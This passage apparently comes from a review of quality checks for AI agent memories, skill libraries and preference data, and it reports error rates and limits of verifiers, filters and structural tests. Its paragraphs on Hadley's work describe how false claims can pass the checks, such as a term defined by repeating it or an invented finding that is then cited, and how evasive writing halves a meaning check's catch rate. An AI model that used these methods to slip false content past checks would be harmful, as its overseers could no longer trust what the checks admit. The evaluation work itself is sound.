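For three of the four models, most of the improvement over ReasoningBank came from the one-time filter. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the filter added at most 1.3 points, and continuing to use the score added another 1.5 to 2.8 points.

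The verifier also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared 51,896 of its verdicts on task completion with the benchmarks' own results and found a false-positive rate of 9.3%. They also followed 60 wrongly accepted runs, and MemGuard's later steps kept 38 of them from becoming active memories. When they simulated 30% label noise, MemGuard lost less accuracy than the one-time filter. They warn that this does not guarantee protection against systematic errors. If the verifier consistently overrates one kind of memory, the same score is used to admit it, raise its search rank and sometimes keep it over a correct memory that conflicts with it. These results also come only from MemGuard's own developers.

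Developers can use similar thresholds for preference data. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no fixed zero, so a threshold has to apply to the gap between two outputs' scores. Keeping only pairs with a large gap removes pairs with similar scores, which are more likely to have the wrong label. But it also favours pairs in which the reward model is badly wrong.

In the four-output example, suppose a developer draws pairs of different outputs from the base model and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The unacceptable output D, which has the highest score, is preferred in 15% of pairs. If the developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 2, D is preferred in 35% of them.

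Some data pipelines use two thresholds. CuratorKIT, a software library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), can use a classifier to rate how toxic a text is. By default, it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5, and it can send the rest to a language model. A text that passes this check isn't necessarily a good answer.

Each example also has a permanent record of the steps that processed it, and rejected examples keep the reason they were rejected. If a check later proves faulty, developers can find the examples it affected. The paper describes the software and leaves the tests of its quality checks to a companion study.

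### What different checks can observe

Li lists the checks available to 35 representative skill systems. They differ mainly in how directly they observe a skill in use:

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | A program's results on chosen inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Trial run | The result of using the skill on a task | Failures on other tasks |
| Judge with a scoring guide | The skill's text or a record of its use | Errors that the judge also makes |
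| Held-out tasks | Whether the skill improves results on tasks not used to write it | Rare harms and unfamiliar tasks |
| Behaviour test | A sample of what the model does when the skill is part of its weights | Behaviour outside the sample |

Programs are the easiest skills to test because a machine can run them. Written lessons are harder to test, and all three systems in the list that store them have only indirect checks. Of the 35 systems in the list, seven have only indirect checks and two have none. The list does not record how accurate the checks are. Li also cites a benchmark in which agents used their skills often without much benefit, so frequent use is weak evidence that a skill is worth storing.

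### What checks let through and what they refuse

Some checks test only whether an entry has the right parts. In *CANONIC*, Hadley (2026) describes a system that admits a claim to a collection of documents if the claim's terms are defined, it cites a recorded piece of evidence, and that evidence falls within a declared period. A program can check all three conditions quickly and without judgement.

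A false claim can pass every test. An author can define a term by repeating it, record an invented finding and then cite the record, or choose a period that leaves out unfavourable evidence. Hadley tested the approach with models from several providers on a preregistered benchmark covering ordinary synthetic content, content designed to fool the checks, unfamiliar subjects and real-world material. Whether a claim passed the structural tests was statistically independent of whether it was true. A separate check of meaning did not solve the problem either, since the share of bad claims it caught fell by half when content was written to evade it.

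Hadley concludes that such tests make claims traceable but can't filter out false ones. The collection he built with the system is a single case, and he wrote both its content and its checks. This makes his negative finding more credible than a favourable one would be, but nobody else has confirmed it.

A check can also refuse entries that are true. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that two existing pipelines had written from long conversations. Each memory came with citations to the passages it was based on, but these were often incomplete. When the researchers included up to 12 earlier passages, nearly 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported turned out to have support. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

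Three language models then decided which memories to store. Of these memories, 391 had a clear reference label, with 313 labeled as supported by the conversation and 78 as unsupported. The labels came from two model assessments, with a blinded review to settle disagreements, so they may contain errors too.

The table covers the supported memories whose citations were incomplete. It gives the share that each model accepted.

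| Model | Citations only | With earlier passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.1% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.7% | 98.2% |

With citations alone, Gemma wrongly refused 42% of these memories. The extra passages fixed most of these errors but did not reliably help the models reject unsupported memories. Across models and methods, the models still accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported memories, and the extra passages alone increased that share for two of the models.

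With citations only, Qwen accepted 90.4% of supported memories and 84.6% of unsupported ones. The check would therefore barely reduce the share of unsupported memories, from 20% of those proposed to 19% of those stored. A version that also checked the relations between facts, such as whether a new job was the reason for a move, reduced the share to about 17%. With only 78 unsupported memories, that improvement could be due to chance.

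Either kind of error, a distorted memory or a missing one, could make answers worse in later tests. Adding more checks can introduce more errors. When Liu and Zhao asked a model to verify two or four extra details that they knew to be true, it could become more likely to refuse a valid memory. Such mistakes add up when an entry must pass every check. If six checks each wrongly refused 5% of good entries, independently of one another, together they would refuse 26%.
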